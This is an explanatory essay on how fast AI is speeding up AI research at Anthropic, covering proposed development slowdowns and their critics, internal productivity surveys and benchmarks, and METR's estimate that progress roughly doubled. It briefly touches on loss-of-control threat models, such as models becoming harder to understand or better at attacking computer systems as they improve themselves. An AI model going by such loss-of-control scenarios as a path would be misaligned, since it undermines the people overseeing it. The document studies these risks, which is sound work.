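Eli Lifland reached similar numbers in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that built the model Gould and Bostock used, so the two results are not independent. He projects that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. By his estimate, the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue during it. Lifland says these figures are very uncertain.

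Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but wants longer ones. His larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

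The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only sane thing is to stop the car. He calculated the 84 days above, and he considers six generations before humans lose control an optimistic guess. He objects most to Anthropic making the longer wait conditional on its rivals doing the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do.

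Amodei had already rejected a general pause in Part 2, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This answers Häggström only if a less careful rival would soon take Anthropic's place. If rivals needed many months to catch up, or if Anthropic's stopping shocked governments into acting, stopping alone could achieve a good deal.

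In June, Anthropic was somewhat more open to a pause. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having the *option* of a slowdown or temporary pause, and that they expected Anthropic to take part if other leading developers verifiably did too. A pause on those terms would remove much of Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, though not his concern about losing the benefits. Fortune (2026) overstated the company's position when it reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause.

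Other critics suspect the company's motives. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself and burden its competitors. Amodei had acknowledged this accusation in September and replied that Anthropic had always tried to put caution ahead of profit. In Part 2, he added that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. As Parekh points out, Amodei's proposed law would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small firms.

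The charge of self-interest fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory audits and risk assessments cost a small competitor near the frontier proportionally more than they cost Anthropic. But a waiting period delays whichever company has just trained a much stronger model, which is often Anthropic. Even if the plan is self-interested, its forecast of how fast AI is improving AI could still be correct.

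### A change of mind?

Since 2024, the forecast has mostly changed in emphasis. Anthropic had already written in 2023 that feedback loops could make progress very swift, and Amodei wrote in his footnote that AI would keep getting smarter quickly. As Anthropic's own models took over more of the work, he grew more confident that the loop mattered before powerful AI arrived.

He once left self-improvement to a footnote, but it later became his first reason for slowing down. The footnote was about how fast science would advance, which is limited by laboratory work and clinical trials. These don't limit a loss of control in the same way, because a model can become harder to understand, or better at attacking computer systems, without any biological experiments. Self-improvement can therefore matter a great deal for safety even if it does little to speed up medicine.

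Amodei did change his mind about how to respond. In September he wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities. He still thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By June, he had also moved from asking for transparency to asking for binding regulation, and five months later he wanted the law to limit how soon one model could help build the next.

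## What do measurements at Anthropic show about AI speeding up AI research?

How urgent a slowdown is depends partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and until 2026 outsiders had little evidence of this except the impressions of company leaders. In February Amodei told Patel that the share of code written by AI was "a very weak criterion" for how much it helped. He guessed that coding models were speeding up the work by about 15–20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Anthropic later published a good deal of internal data in *When AI builds itself*. By October METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

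### From lines of code to research

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably an undercount, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining code includes files that no human wrote either. But the share has little to do with speed. Patel pointed out to Amodei that compilers, which turn a programmer's instructions into machine code, already write all the lines in that sense.

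The amount of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025. Favaro and Clark, who wrote the June report, said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

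Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what eight times the code would mean for research. He used a standard formula from economics:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β was one half and researchers do no more of anything else, writing eight times as much code multiplies their output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers must be coding far more than eight times faster to write eight times as much code in less time, and they can spend the hours they save on other work.

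The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may take more lines to do the same job, and people now ask it for things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project. Allowing for this, he estimated that each researcher produces about 2.5 times as much as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

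That still wouldn't make AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because research needs computation as well as people. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speed-up is the speed-up in labour raised to the power of 0.55. By that rule, 2.5 times the output per researcher makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress would take about 3.5 times the output per researcher.

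In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, 130 employees from its research teams estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, compared with what they would have produced with no AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway, which should exclude Kwa's diagrams. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

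In a METR trial in 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who remained probably benefited less from it, so the new data are likely to understate the speed-up.

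Anthropic also runs a test that measures code speed instead of relying on people's impressions. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

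The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold on the same task is more meaningful, but the task suits AI unusually well because the goal is fixed and Claude can time every attempt.

In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on it for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized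 models.

### Can Claude tell which experiment to run?

Favaro and Clark think people are still better than AI at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. An AI that built its successor alone would need to make all of these judgments. Anthropic tested a small part of this ability, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing.

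Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged to have the better idea 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview.

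Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote.

Anthropic ran this second test mainly to check that the judge wasn't biased. If the judging Claude simply liked answers that sounded like its own, it should have favoured them here too. The low score is therefore some reassurance about the 64%. It also shows how far Claude was from replacing the researcher. Suppose every moment in a project were of one kind or the other, and researchers went astray in a share *f* of them. Claude's overall rate of winning would be

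0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*)

which passes 50% only if *f* is above about 68%. In other words, Claude's choices would be better overall only if researchers went wrong about two times in three. This is a rough calculation, since most real moments lie somewhere between the two kinds, and the 20% is for the models in general rather than for Mythos Preview. It may also be a little unfair to Claude, because when someone has already made a strong move, often the best one can do is match it.

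So in the spring of 2026 Claude could be a useful second opinion for a researcher who was stuck. Working alone, it would also have had to recognize when it was stuck and when to keep a good plan. The test doesn't cover choosing a research project, because a person had always done that before the session began. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months suggests that at least one kind of judgment is getting better, although with only 129 moments each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points.

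### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of these figures describe how much work people and models get done. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined whether the models themselves were improving faster, which is closer to what Amodei and Clark were forecasting.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computation, staffing and the use of AI. They did not try out the unreleased models, and had not asked to.

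Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. The ratio of the two rates, called the acceleration factor, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes almost two years' worth of progress at its earlier pace in one year.

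The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

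A faster trend is also hard to tell from a single jump. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its scores had been rising by about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the old trend. Someone looking only at public models could conclude that Mythos was a one-off. METR could also see newer models that Anthropic had not released, and these made a lasting change look more likely.

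Weighing all the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at 1.7. Amodei's guess in February was equivalent to 1.15 or 1.2. If his guess and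 METR's are both about right, AI's contribution more than tripled in eight months, but he and METR used different methods.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the missing material could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and the concern would make little sense if there were no acceleration to copy. But the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgment for the most important parts of the case.

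### Does a doubled rate mean the rate will keep rising?

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies train them with more computation and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth. If computation keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows for algorithms improving between two and three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, about four to nine times.

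Even that would not be enough for long, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. The number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra guesses that AI now boosts labour about tenfold. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff put the boost at about twelvefold, but they voted with emoji and METR gave the result very little weight.

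Ideas become harder to find over time, so if progress has really stayed at twice the old rate for months, AI's help has probably been growing, which an intelligence explosion would require. If that help stopped growing, progress would start to slow down again. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average for the period since October 2025, so it can't show by itself whether the pace was still increasing at the end of that period.

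*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a fixed date. For growth to head towards infinity at a fixed date, the time between one improved AI and the next has to shrink rapidly towards zero. That would be impossible if each improvement needed a training run that takes weeks, however capable the AI that planned the run.

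Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR said publicly that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

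Lifland and his co-authors changed their forecasts because of the evidence. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that before 2029 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. By 10 November all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

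The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, the company meets this threshold if it observes *or expects* progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible reason for the increase.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up AI research substantially, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

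The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but Anthropic was so close to its threshold that it couldn't be sure it was still below it. Most readers would have taken the sentence to mean that the company was safely below. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then.

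In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's evidence included another staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could automate all of it.

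In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic could therefore accept that it had met the threshold without accepting that AI had already doubled its progress. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that AI already has. The disagreement may be partly about the baseline. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered much. If that average includes an unusually slow stretch, which METR considers possible, the rate of progress could have doubled by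 METR's measure but not by the policy's.

### Is it marketing?

The June report drew considerable suspicion. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University said that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful, but not that it has made "a great leap". He also doubted that Anthropic really wants to slow down. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. The report came out days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, and not long after investors valued it at nearly $1 trillion.

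Others were less harsh. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, a roundup of reactions, the business professor Ethan Mollick sees some marketing in the report along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". After METR's assessment, the LessWrong writer invertedpassion (2026) raised the commercial motive again in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, which points out that a company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to accelerate. invertedpassion still thinks that a crude form of self-improvement is under way.

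METR's work addresses Giansiracusa's point about code fairly well. Its index measures what the models can do, so it would not rise just because engineers merged more lines of code. METR also had little reason to favor Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration.

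In its August risk report, Anthropic gave the public the impression of a smaller speed-up than its private figures supported, which also counts against the view that the company simply exaggerates. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was being modest, because a company can want investors to hear about rapid progress and regulators to hear that it is still below a safety threshold.

METR can't fully answer the suspicion, because Anthropic supplied the data and decided what METR could publish. The company could also turn down individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He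 said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.
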